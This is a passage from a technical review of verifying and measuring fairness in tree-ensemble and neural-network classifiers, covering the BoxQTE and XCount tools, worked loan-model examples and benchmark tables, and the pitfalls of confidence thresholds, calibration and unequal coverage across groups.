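| 600 or more | 2–4 | 50 or over | 0.43 | approve | 0.606 |

Zhao and colleagues use this model to illustrate the boxes and the solver's formula, and it is small enough to work out the measures by hand. With κ at 0.8 and tolerances of 5 on income and age, as in their example, only three boxes have a confidence above κ, and all three are approvals of people under 50. Their volumes are 300 × 2 × 50, 600 × 1 × 50 and 600 × 2 × 50, or 120,000 in total. The input space has a volume of 1,000 × 5 × 101 = 505,000, so coverage is 24%.

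The model rejects only people aged 50 or over. A confident applicant can therefore have a rejected partner only if they are between 45 and 49:

- With race code 0 or 1, they have a rejected partner of race 2 at every income in the box, which makes 300 × 2 × 5 = 3,000 violating inputs.
- With race code 2, their partner must have another code. The model rejects other races only below an income of 300, so the applicant's income must be below 305. This makes 305 × 1 × 5 = 1,525.
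- With race code 3 or 4, they again have a rejected partner of race 2 at every income, which makes 600 × 2 × 5 = 6,000.

The total is 10,525, and the fairness measure is 1 − 10,525/120,000, or 91.2%. The same method gives the other values:

| κ | Coverage | Attribute-flip fairness | Robustness | Joint property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 69.7% | 97.3% | 66.8% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 100% | 97.5% | 91.2% |

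At κ = 0.8, no confident applicant fails the attribute-flip test and 2.5% fail the robustness test, but 8.8% fail the joint test. The earlier two-group example showed the same pattern, but nobody designed this model to show it. For example, the model approves an applicant with income 500, race code 3 and age 49. It would still approve the applicant if only the race code changed, or if only the age changed to 51, but it would reject the applicant if the race code were 2 and the age were 51.

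The measure can also fall as κ rises, whereas a yes-or-no verdict can only change from no to yes. Raising κ to 0.81 excludes the box with a confidence of 0.802. Only 5% of that box's inputs were violations, so the measure falls to 90% for the remaining boxes. Violations persist up to the model's highest confidence, 0.911, so a search for the smallest safe threshold would end with a certificate that covers no inputs, even though the property holds for 90% of the inputs about which the model is confident.

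### Finding the boxes with a solver

Real ensembles have far too many combinations to list. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, although most are empty. BoxQTE uses the logic solver Z3 to find only the combinations that matter. Three kinds of search run in parallel:

1. One looks for boxes with a confidence above κ. Whenever the solver finds a box, BoxQTE adds a rule that excludes it and asks again, until the solver returns "unsat".
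2. For each confident box, another search looks for partner boxes, which have the opposite class and contain a permitted partner. It excludes each one it finds in the same way.
3. A third looks for boxes with a confidence of κ or less.

The confidence condition needs no approximation. For κ = 0.8, the solver only has to check whether the leaf values add up to more than 1.386 or less than −1.386.

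Each pair of boxes contributes a region of violating inputs. BoxQTE finds this region by widening the partner box by ε in every non-sensitive feature and keeping the part of the confident box that lies inside the widened box. In the loan model, the partner box for ages 50 to 100 widens to start at 45, so it overlaps a box for people under 50 at ages 45 to 49. BoxQTE handles the sensitive attribute separately. If the partner box allows only one race, BoxQTE removes inputs of that race from the region. If the partner box allows several, every input has a partner of another race, so BoxQTE removes none.

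These regions can overlap, so BoxQTE then takes their union. In the loan model, the confident box for race codes 0 and 1 has two partner boxes. The box for race 2 contributes the 3,000 violating inputs counted above. The box for rejected applicants with an income below 300 contributes 50 inputs with incomes from 300 to 305, all of which are already among the 3,000.

The printed rule for the sensitive attribute works only when the query lists a single one. Suppose the query lists both gender and race, and a partner box contains only white women. The rule keeps only inputs that differ in both attributes, but Zhao and colleagues' definition requires a difference in at least one, so white men and black women should count too. A program that followed the printed rule would miss violations involving these inputs and report a measure that is too high. The published experiments are unaffected because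 they all list a single attribute.

### Bounds while the search is running

BoxQTE can stop at any time and return a lower and an upper bound. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, the search has found 20 with a confidence of κ or less. It has also examined 60 confident inputs and found that 6 violate the property. The other 20 are unknown.

In the worst case, all 20 are confident and violate the property. Then 54 out of 80 confident inputs pass, and the measure is 0.675. In the best case, all 20 are confident and pass, which makes 74 out of 80, or 0.925. If some of the 20 turn out to be below κ, they leave the calculation and the measure falls somewhere between these values. In general, let T be the total volume, U the volume known to be at or below κ, E the confident volume examined so far and V the violating volume found in it:

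(E − V) / (T − U) ≤ fairness measure ≤ (T − U − V) / (T − U)

The gap between the bounds is 1 − E/(T − U), which is 0.25 in the example. It depends only on how much of the space is still unknown, not on the number of violations, so BoxQTE examines the largest confident boxes first. The third search also narrows the gap. If it finds five more inputs below κ, the bounds tighten to 0.72 and 0.92.

### Comparison with repeated splitting

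Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier tool that measured fairness in tree ensembles, so they built CegarQuant for comparison. It follows the approach of FairQuant and DeepGemini. It uses the solver to check whether a region of the input space contains a violation, certifies the region if there is none, and otherwise splits it in two. It gives only a lower bound. One version splits a randomly chosen feature at the midpoint, another splits at a threshold that appears in one of the trees, and a mixed version uses thresholds first and random splits afterwards.

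The experiments used the Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS, German Credit and Law School datasets. For each one, Zhao and colleagues built an ensemble of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 3, using XGBoost, a program that trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. More or deeper trees did not make the models much more accurate. The tolerance was either zero or 10% of each numerical feature's range. In the loan example, 10% would give income a tolerance of 100. The comparison used κ = 0.5, which exempts nobody, and a time limit of 600 seconds.

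| Tool | Finished, ε = 0 | Finished, ε = 10% of range | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxQTE | 10 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 131 seconds |
| CegarQuant, random cuts | 5 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 495 seconds |
| CegarQuant, tree thresholds | 9 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 228 seconds |
| CegarQuant, mixed | 6 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 499 seconds |

At ε = 0, the two tools' running times are fairly close. The threshold version of CegarQuant took 5 seconds for gender in COMPAS, compared with 34 for BoxQTE, and was also faster on Bank Marketing. With a tolerance, BoxQTE has the advantage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that splitting becomes less effective because boxes overlap with the widened partner boxes. The loan model is an example. Its violations lie between the ages of 45 and 49, but its trees test age only at 50. Cutting at tree thresholds therefore can't separate people aged 45 to 49 from those aged 20, so CegarQuant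 can't certify either group. On Adult, the threshold version ran out of cuts after about 190 seconds with almost nothing certified.

A tolerance also slows BoxQTE. Its average time for the ten fairness settings rose from 48 seconds to 191 seconds. On Law School, it took more than 540 of the 600 seconds allowed.

Zhao and colleagues also ran BoxQTE on the 15 settings with a tolerance at κ = 0.7. It finished all of them in 129 seconds on average, down from 186 seconds at κ = 0.5, presumably because fewer boxes are confident. They used these runs to test three shortcuts:

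- Without "box blocking", which skips partner boxes that would only add violations already found, three Law School runs did not finish and the average time rose to 184 seconds.
- Without splitting a search into smaller ones once it has more than 100 excluded boxes, the same three runs did not finish and their bounds were still more than 0.5 apart.
- Without examining the largest boxes first, all runs finished and took about the same time, but the bounds narrowed much later. In one run, the gap after 250 seconds was 0.605, compared with 0.014 for the full version.

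Someone who needs only a rough answer would benefit most from the last of these.

### The values that Zhao and colleagues report

The paper's tables give the measure only for attribute-flip fairness at κ = 0.5. For the joint property and for robustness, they list the final gap between the bounds and each run's time, and a few plots show the gap closing. BoxQTE calculated the joint measure exactly in every setting, but the tables give no value of it for a positive tolerance.

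The CegarQuant results partly make up for this. CegarQuant has no upper bound of its own, so its reported gap is presumably the distance from its lower bound to 1. The attribute-flip results support this reading. For age in Bank Marketing, the mixed version stopped with a gap of 0.08, close to the exact share of violations, 0.0817. If that reading is right, subtracting the smallest reported gap from 1 gives a lower bound on each missing measure. The table lists these bounds for the runs with a 10% tolerance, all at κ = 0.5.

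| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Attribute-flip measure | Joint measure is at least | Robustness measure is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Age | 0.9964 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Adult | Race | 1.0000 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Adult | Gender | 1.0000 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Bank Marketing | Age | 0.9183 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.9715 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.9854 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| German Credit | Age | 0.9996 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
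| German Credit | Gender | 0.9781 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Law School | Race | 0.9991 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law School | Gender | 1.0000 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Three of the ten models have an attribute-flip measure of 1, so their decisions never depend on that attribute. For these models, the joint property and robustness are the same requirement, and the table uses the better of the two bounds for both. BoxQTE's times are consistent with this. On Adult with a tolerance, it took 89.7 seconds for both race and gender, and 89.4 seconds for robustness.

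Many of the lower bounds are too loose to show how much the tolerance matters. COMPAS is the exception, since all three versions of CegarQuant ended with nearly the same gap there, which suggests that their bounds are close to the true values. If so, about 20% of inputs fail the joint test for race, compared with 3% for the attribute flip. But about 18% also fail the robustness test, so most of the joint failures come from inputs near the decision boundary and have little to do with race. A confidence threshold should exempt many of these inputs, but the tables give only times and gaps for the runs at κ = 0.7, not how many inputs were exempted.

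One of the paper's tables labels the rows for COMPAS and Law School "race", but two others label them "age". The rows probably all concern race, because the dataset descriptions name race as the sensitive attribute and the running times for the attribute-flip runs are identical.

### Comparison with fairness testers

BoxQTE stores the violating regions, so it can also produce any number of counterexamples by drawing inputs from them. Zhao and colleagues compared it with four fairness testers, which search for counterexamples by running the model on many inputs. Galhotra and colleagues built one of these, Themis. SG and AFT train a single decision tree to imitate the model and look for violations in that tree first. ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising inputs. None of the four supports a tolerance or a confidence threshold, so the comparison had to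 use ε = 0 and κ = 0.5.

Each tester ran for an hour. BoxQTE first measured the model and then drew a million inputs from the violating regions. These are the numbers of violations for the seven models that have any:

| Model | Share violating | BoxQTE | AFT | ExpGA | Themis | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 0.36% | 1,000,000 | 94,328 | 6,801 | 91 | 309 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.17% | 1,000,000 | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 | 1,744 |
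| COMPAS, race | 2.85% | 31,658 | 15,754 | 105 | 1,140 | 98 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.46% | 8,118 | 3,793 | 319 | 1,678 | 113 |
| German Credit, age | 0.04% | 999,987 | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |
| German Credit, gender | 2.19% | 999,997 | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
| Law School, race | 0.09% | 999,999 | 0 | 18,481 | 75 | 0 |

BoxQTE took between 30 and 230 seconds for each of these models. Its totals are not very informative about the models, because the sample size of one million determines them. COMPAS has only six features, so there are fewer different inputs to draw. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because BoxQTE uses the trees themselves while the testers use only the model's outputs, so only the testers would work on a model that a company keeps secret.

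Testers can miss rare violations. AFT found the most violations on average among the four testers, but AFT and SG both found none in the Law School model, where ExpGA found more than 18,000. A developer who ran only AFT or SG for an hour might have concluded that the model was fair.

### Volume and population

The German Credit model has a measure of 0.9996 for age, but its 20 features allow so many combinations that the remaining 0.04% is still an enormous number of inputs. A sample of a million violating inputs contained 999,987 different ones. Neither the measure nor the sample shows how many real applicants the model would treat differently because of their age.

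Like FairQuant's percentage, the measure weights inputs by volume, not by how common they are. In the loan model, ages run from 0 to 100, and children make up 36% of the confident inputs. None of them violates the property, because all the violations are between ages 45 and 49. Leaving out everyone under 18 lowers the joint measure from 91.2% to 86.3%. If most applicants were in their late forties, a measure weighted by how common inputs are would be much lower.

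Single counterexamples have the same problem. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, show two meaningless blobs that an ensemble trained on handwritten digits classifies as a 3 and an 8. Their tool, SViM, looks for pairs that resemble real data. One of its methods favors pairs in which each feature has a common value, and another avoids regions with few data points. The first can still produce unlikely inputs, since two common values may rarely occur together.

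An alternative to measuring volume is to count real people, as FairNNV does. Zhang and Sun also scored their trained networks on the people in the test data. With little extra work, BoxQTE could count how many people in a dataset fall inside the violating regions, but this count would miss a fault that affects only people who are rare in the dataset.

A compromise is to use a population model, which assigns a probability to every combination of features and so also covers people who are not in the data. BoxQTE's bounds would remain valid if each box were measured by its probability instead of its volume, because the derivation only adds and subtracts the sizes of non-overlapping boxes. A box's probability is easy to calculate if the features are independent and harder otherwise.

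Researchers on group fairness have used such models for a decade, because approval rates are defined only relative to a population. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggested that a government agency could publish one, perhaps based on census data, for everyone to verify against. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) points out that developers can also fit one to their data. The choice of model affects both the result of verification and how hard it is. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a network for which a verifier reached an answer in 56 seconds under a distribution that allowed negative ages. Under a realistic distribution, the verifier had no answer after 15 minutes, because more of the probability lay where the network's decision boundary was complicated.

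A developer who wants to repair a model also needs to know where the violations are. BoxQTE's regions show this, but a long list of boxes is hard to read. The earlier paper *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) describes where a model is fair instead. It produces logical rules that people can read, and the model is certain to be fair to anyone who meets one of them. For the loan model at κ = 0.5 and ε = 0, such a rule could be "income of at least 600".

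### Why larger ensembles are difficult

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that BoxQTE's workload grows steeply with ensemble size, because the number of boxes usually grows exponentially and the tool has to consider pairs of them. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) proved that even a yes-or-no check of attribute-flip fairness is NP-hard for trees of depth 3 or more, so no known method is fast in every case.

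Varshney and colleagues extended this to trees with a single split. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly k. For each number, they build a tree that returns the number if a yes-or-no feature is on and 0 if it is off. One more tree returns −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5, depending on the sensitive attribute. If the numbers whose features are on add up to k, the total is −0.5 for one group and +0.5 for the other, so changing the group changes the answer. Otherwise, the total has the same sign for both groups. A fast fairness check would therefore also solve subset-sum quickly, and nobody knows how to do that for all lists.

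A method can still work well on typical models when the problem is hard in the worst case. SViM can check ensembles of up to 800 trees with a depth of 8, far larger than those in the BoxQTE experiments, but it searches for one pair and does not measure how often the property holds.

BoxQTE also handles only two classes so far. For models like those in the experiments, Zhao and colleagues suggest extending it with the softmax approximation from 2024. This need not make the results less exact. The confidence is constant within a box, so the tool could use the approximation to find candidate boxes and then calculate each one's true confidence.

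### Counting regions instead of volume

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures the same kind of model by counting regions. Naik and colleagues presented their tool, XCount, at the verification conference CAV. They write that they know of no earlier work that quantifies fairness in tree ensembles, but the BoxQTE preprint appeared five months before theirs.

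XCount cuts each feature at every threshold the trees use for it, which divides the input space into a grid. A region of this grid is sensitive if changing only the sensitive features can move the model's score by more than a chosen gap. The paper's small example has two features, one of them sensitive, with two thresholds each, so the grid has nine regions. Between two neighboring regions, moving the sensitive feature across one threshold changes the score from −15 to 70, a difference of 85. With a gap of 80, those two regions are sensitive and the other seven are not.

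This property differs from ε-κ-fairness because it has no confidence threshold, requires the non-sensitive features to stay in the same part of the grid, and concerns the score rather than the class. A large drop in the score counts even if the applicant still gets the loan, while a small drop that turns an approval into a rejection does not.

XCount estimates the count by sampling. It solves a separate problem for each pair of settings of the sensitive features, but the same region can appear in the solutions to several problems. To avoid counting a region twice, XCount keeps a random sample of the distinct regions found so far. Whenever the sample grows too large, XCount discards about half of it and halves the sampling rate. At the end, it divides the size of the sample by the rate. In the experiments, this guaranteed a result within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability.

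Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6 and a 30-minute limit. XCount solved 1,552, and the best general-purpose counting tool solved 721. Where exact counts were available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of the exact count. XCount finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. Each problem treats a single feature as sensitive. Naik and colleagues mostly chose these features at random, eight per model, so the problems test the tool's speed more than the models' fairness.

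A count of regions depends on how finely the trees cut the space. If a model tests income at both 300 and 301, the narrow strip between them counts as much as everything above 301. Adding a threshold that has no effect on any decision also changes the count. To compare Adult models trained with different amounts of regularisation, Naik and colleagues therefore cut the space at the thresholds of all the models together, so every model had the same grid. The number of sensitive regions fell as regularisation increased, while accuracy stayed at about 86%.

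The paper also suggests that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, and that a bank could show with high confidence that its model complies. But 1% of the regions can contain far more than 1% of the applicants, or none, so such a rule would also have to specify a population.

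## What a confidence threshold leaves out

A certificate of ε-κ-fairness covers only the inputs whose confidence exceeds κ, so whoever sets κ also decides whom the certificate covers. If κ is high enough, the certificate covers nobody. At lower values, it may cover a much larger share of one group than of another.

### Certificates that cover nobody

If no input has a confidence above κ, no pair can violate the property, so the solver returns "unsat" and the proof is correct but worthless. Kresse and colleagues found such cases among their own robustness results. On Adult, they searched for the smallest safe κ when every numerical feature may move by four or five buckets. The search returned a threshold that no valid input could reach, so the networks are not robust at any useful threshold at those tolerances.

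Kresse and colleagues discovered this by searching for a witness, an input whose confidence reaches the threshold. They found one for every fairness threshold they reported, and they point out that the 2024 verifier did not include this check. The search needs only one copy of the network, so it should be far easier than the proof.

As TwoSafe works through the input space, it tests the centre of each zonotope for a witness, a point where the network is confident enough to meet the threshold. This takes little extra work, but failing to find a witness this way does not prove that none exists. Athavale and colleagues found no witness for the aircraft network, ACAS Xu, even though one of the proofs for that network took 168,798 splits. If TwoSafe tested a centre after each split, the network fell short of the threshold at a very large number of points, and the certificate may well be empty.

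A witness shows only that at least one input exceeds κ, not how many do, and that input may be a combination of features that no real applicant has. A developer can learn more, without a solver, by running the classifier on a dataset and counting the people whose confidence scores exceed κ.

### Does calibration solve the problem?

Athavale and colleagues acknowledged the problem of empty certificates in 2024. They replied that an accurate but unconfident network is undesirable anyway, because it is miscalibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the decisions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. They regard improving calibration as a separate field of research.

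The reply works for very accurate networks. A calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, so it must be at least that confident about someone in the data. The Law School network is 94% accurate, so if it were calibrated, no threshold below 0.94 could exclude everyone in the data.

The German Credit network is only 71% accurate, and its smallest safe confidence threshold for robustness is 0.75. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks. A network that approved everyone with a confidence of 0.70 would be calibrated and almost as accurate as the real one, but its confidence would never exceed 0.75. In this case, therefore, calibration does not rule out a certificate that covers nobody.

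### Same decisions, different confidence

A developer can also change a network's confidence without changing any of its decisions. If we multiply all the weights and biases in the last layer by 2, every output doubles. The largest output is still the largest, so every applicant gets the same answer as before. But the gaps between the outputs double too, and the confidence depends on those gaps. With two classes, multiplying the last layer by s turns a threshold κ into

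κ′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − κ)/κ)ˢ)

The table applies this to the German Credit network's threshold of 0.75 and to an applicant whose original confidence is 0.80.

| Multiplier | Smallest safe κ | The applicant's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.527 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

All five networks make the same decisions and their certificates cover the same people, so a smallest safe κ of 0.53 is no better than one of 0.996. Comparing two networks by this number alone is meaningless. The threshold of 0.999 reported for COMPAS is hard to interpret for the same reason.

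A fixed requirement would be easy to game. Suppose a regulator demands a proof at κ = 0.8, and a bank's two-class network is safe only above 0.95. The bank can multiply the last layer by 0.47, which lowers the smallest safe threshold to just below 0.8. The network now passes, although its decisions are the same for every applicant. The proof covers only the applicants whom the network originally classified with confidence above 0.95.

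Other classifiers allow similar tricks. In a boosted tree ensemble, a developer can multiply every leaf value by the same number. In a logic gate network, a developer can give each class the same number of extra gates that always output 1. For the applicant with 40 ones for "approve" and 10 for "reject", adding 50 ones to each class lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.6.

With three or more classes, rescaling the outputs can also change who is covered. Suppose that, for one applicant, the highest of three outputs exceeds each of the others by 2, which gives a confidence of 0.79. For a second applicant, the highest output exceeds one of the others by 1.5 and the other by a very wide margin, which gives 0.82. A threshold of 0.8 covers only the second applicant. Doubling the outputs raises the confidences to 0.96 and 0.95, so any threshold that covers the second applicant also covers the first.

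Calibration helps here because it ties the confidence scale to the data. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the outputs by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible on held-out cases. A developer should calibrate before certification, since calibrating afterwards changes what κ means.

A network can be calibrated overall but not within each group. Suppose equal numbers of men and women receive decisions with confidence 0.8. If these decisions are right 90% of the time for men and 70% for women, overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the stated confidence. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) that developers rarely assess calibration for the whole population, let alone within groups.

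A developer can instead start by choosing the coverage, which is the share of cases that the classifier must answer, and then find the threshold that produces it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes this approach for classifiers that may decline to answer. With two classes, a certificate for the 80% of applicants about whom the classifier is most confident means the same thing whatever the multiplier.

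### Who falls below the threshold

The people below κ are those near the decision boundary. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied how their predictions vary between models that are almost equally accurate. They start from an ideal classifier that knows each person's true probability p of a positive outcome. They then consider every way of changing its answers that costs no more than a fixed amount of accuracy. For large datasets, they prove that the share of these models that flip a given person's answer approaches

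1 / (1 + e^(Cw)), where w = |2p − 1|

C depends on the dataset and on how much accuracy the models may lose. The ideal classifier's confidence is (1 + w)/2, so the least confident predictions flip most often. If models may lose up to two percentage points of accuracy, they flip on average 12% of predictions in German Credit, 7% in Adult and 5% in a health dataset.

In German Credit, women are more often close to the boundary than men, and in the health dataset people over 60 are closer than younger people. In Adult, men are closer, although women are the disadvantaged group. A threshold may therefore exclude more people from either group, and finding out which requires counting them. Many of the models in this analysis are patterns of answers that no ordinary training method would produce, so the flip rates do not predict those of real models.

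Trying to equalise approval rates can concentrate the changed decisions in one group. In German Credit, with an allowed loss of 0.4 points, an average model flips the decisions for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. The model that best equalises approval rates flips them for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

An overall coverage figure can hide differences between groups. At κ = 0.8, Zhao and colleagues' loan model covers 24% of all inputs, but 15% of those with race code 0 or 1 and 30% of those with the other three codes.

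Equal coverage can also be misleading. In the earlier illustration with groups A and B, a threshold of 0.75 covers half of each group. But the classifier confidently approves 25% of group A and 15% of group B, and confidently rejects 25% of group A and 35% of group B. If the bank decided confident cases immediately and referred the rest, a larger share of group A would get a loan immediately, and a larger share of group B would be refused immediately.

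### When classifiers decline to answer

Research on selective classification, in which a classifier withholds its low-confidence answers, gives more evidence about unequal coverage. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on five image and text datasets where models tend to rely on misleading cues, such as gender when predicting hair colour. Withholding low-confidence answers raised average accuracy on all five datasets but helped some groups much more than others.

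In one task, the model judged how two sentences relate logically. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75%. Accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. On the hair colour task, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model answered fewer cases, because its most confident answers about that group were more often wrong. For such a group, a high κ selects decisions that are more likely to be wrong, and a certificate guarantees only that the permitted changes do not alter those decisions.

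Jones and colleagues also trained models to be about equally accurate in every group when no answers were withheld. Withholding low-confidence answers then improved accuracy in all groups. This training requires knowing each person's group, and developers sometimes lack that information.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, November 2026) measured coverage directly in three models that classify pictures by matching them with text. The study used photographs of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and set the threshold so that each model would answer about 80% of them. Coverage of the worst-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. The threshold applied to the top class's lead over the runner-up, which with two classes ranks inputs exactly as softmax confidence does.

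Switching the score to the largest raw output cut the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate among answered pictures by about 2 points. On a second dataset, of everyday objects in six settings, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points, and for one of the three models it did not narrow the coverage gap. No score was best on both datasets.

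The sizes of these gaps may not carry over to loan applicants, but Sahoo and colleagues prove more generally that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of the group. Checking only broad groups such as "women" may not be enough. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), abstaining on low-confidence cases has a disparate impact on small subgroups, which most evaluations overlook.

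### A better score with no better decisions

The fairness measure can rise because the classifier treats people better, or because people with violating partners fall below κ and leave the denominator. In the illustration with groups A and B, raising κ from 0.65 to 0.70 lifts the joint measure from 86% to 92%. One seventh of the confident applicants drop out, and half of those had a violating partner. The measure no longer counts the applicants in that half, although they still get a different answer from a similar person in the other group.

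This effect can also make two groups look alike. Consider an invented example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.5 | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| κ = 0.8 | 882 of 900 (98%) | 294 of 300 (98%) |

At the higher threshold both groups score 98%, but the certificate excludes 700 women and only 100 men. Sahoo and colleagues warn that a group's error rate can likewise be low because the model abstained on most of the group. They don't report an error rate for a group if the model answered for fewer than 25 of its pictures.

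The danger is greater if developers train a model to improve the measure. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in lending, where a bank learns only whether the people it accepted repay. If the bank measures unfairness among those people alone, optimising its lending policy on that figure can hide the true disparity. Similarly, training for a high fairness measure could lower the model's confidence about people with violating partners without changing the decisions about them.

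An institution could also do this deliberately. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls it "strategic abstention" when an institution uses uncertainty as a reason to defer people it would rather not serve. In the illustration at κ = 0.7, suppose the bank lowers the classifier's confidence for group B alone until nobody in the group exceeds κ. No decision changes, and the joint measure stays at 92%. But the certificate no longer covers anyone in group B, including people the classifier still rejects, though no longer confidently, while approving similar people in group A.

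### Boundary cases and human review

Any classifier that uses a continuous feature needs some exemption, and different answers on either side of a cut-off do not in themselves indicate discrimination. Confidence is a sensible way to identify such cases, provided that it decreases near the boundary.

Letting a classifier decline some cases can make fairness easier to achieve. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier required to decide every case cannot always satisfy certain criteria, such as equal error rates across groups. Zhao and colleagues add that organisations often exclude low-confidence outputs from their decisions. A loan officer who reviews those cases could ask for documents that the classifier isn't given.

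How much it helps to send uncertain predictions to a human officer depends on the review. Sargeant and colleagues examined confidence thresholds under British law, using hypothetical models for consumer credit and reoffending. If uncertain predictions are more common in one group, a uniform threshold sends more of that group's members to a slower process that depends on the individual officer. They argue that this can count as a disadvantage under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is neutral. They also point out that the officer can't predict any better than the model whether an applicant will repay.

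They prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, although they say it is unclear whether this would improve decisions. Flagging also creates a problem for ε-κ-fairness, because officers may follow flagged predictions that the certificate does not cover. If the bank withheld those predictions instead, the classifier would have no influence on the exempted cases. The symmetric property, which ignores pairs with one unconfident answer, would be especially weak if officers saw the flagged predictions.

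### What to report with a certificate

Someone who receives a certificate of ε-κ-fairness needs at least the following:

- The tolerance for each feature, in its own units. A tolerance of 10% of each numerical feature's range, as in the BoxQTE experiments, would allow about 7 years of age and $10,000 of capital gains in the original Adult data.
- The threshold κ, the formula for confidence, and any rescaling of the outputs.
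- The coverage of each group, with favourable and unfavourable decisions counted separately.
- The share of covered inputs that pass, for each group, or bounds on it if the calculation did not finish.
- The weighting of inputs, which may be by volume, by a population model or by the people in a dataset.

Most of this requires little extra work. BoxQTE already calculates the volume of confident inputs. For a neural network, a developer can estimate coverage by group from any representative dataset. For the loan model, the report would look like this:

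| Item | Loan model |
|---|---|
| Tolerances | 5 for income, 5 for age |
| Sensitive attribute | Race, any change |
| Threshold | 0.8, on the sigmoid score of the chosen class |
| Coverage, race codes 0 and 1 | 15% of each, all approvals |
| Coverage, race codes 2, 3 and 4 | 30% of each, all approvals |
| Share that passes, race code 2 | 95% |
| Share that passes, other race codes | 90% |
| Weighting | By volume, with all ages from 0 to 100 counted equally |

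The overall measure of 91.2% would not show that every covered decision is an approval. Rejected applicants enter the calculation only when paired with people who got a loan.
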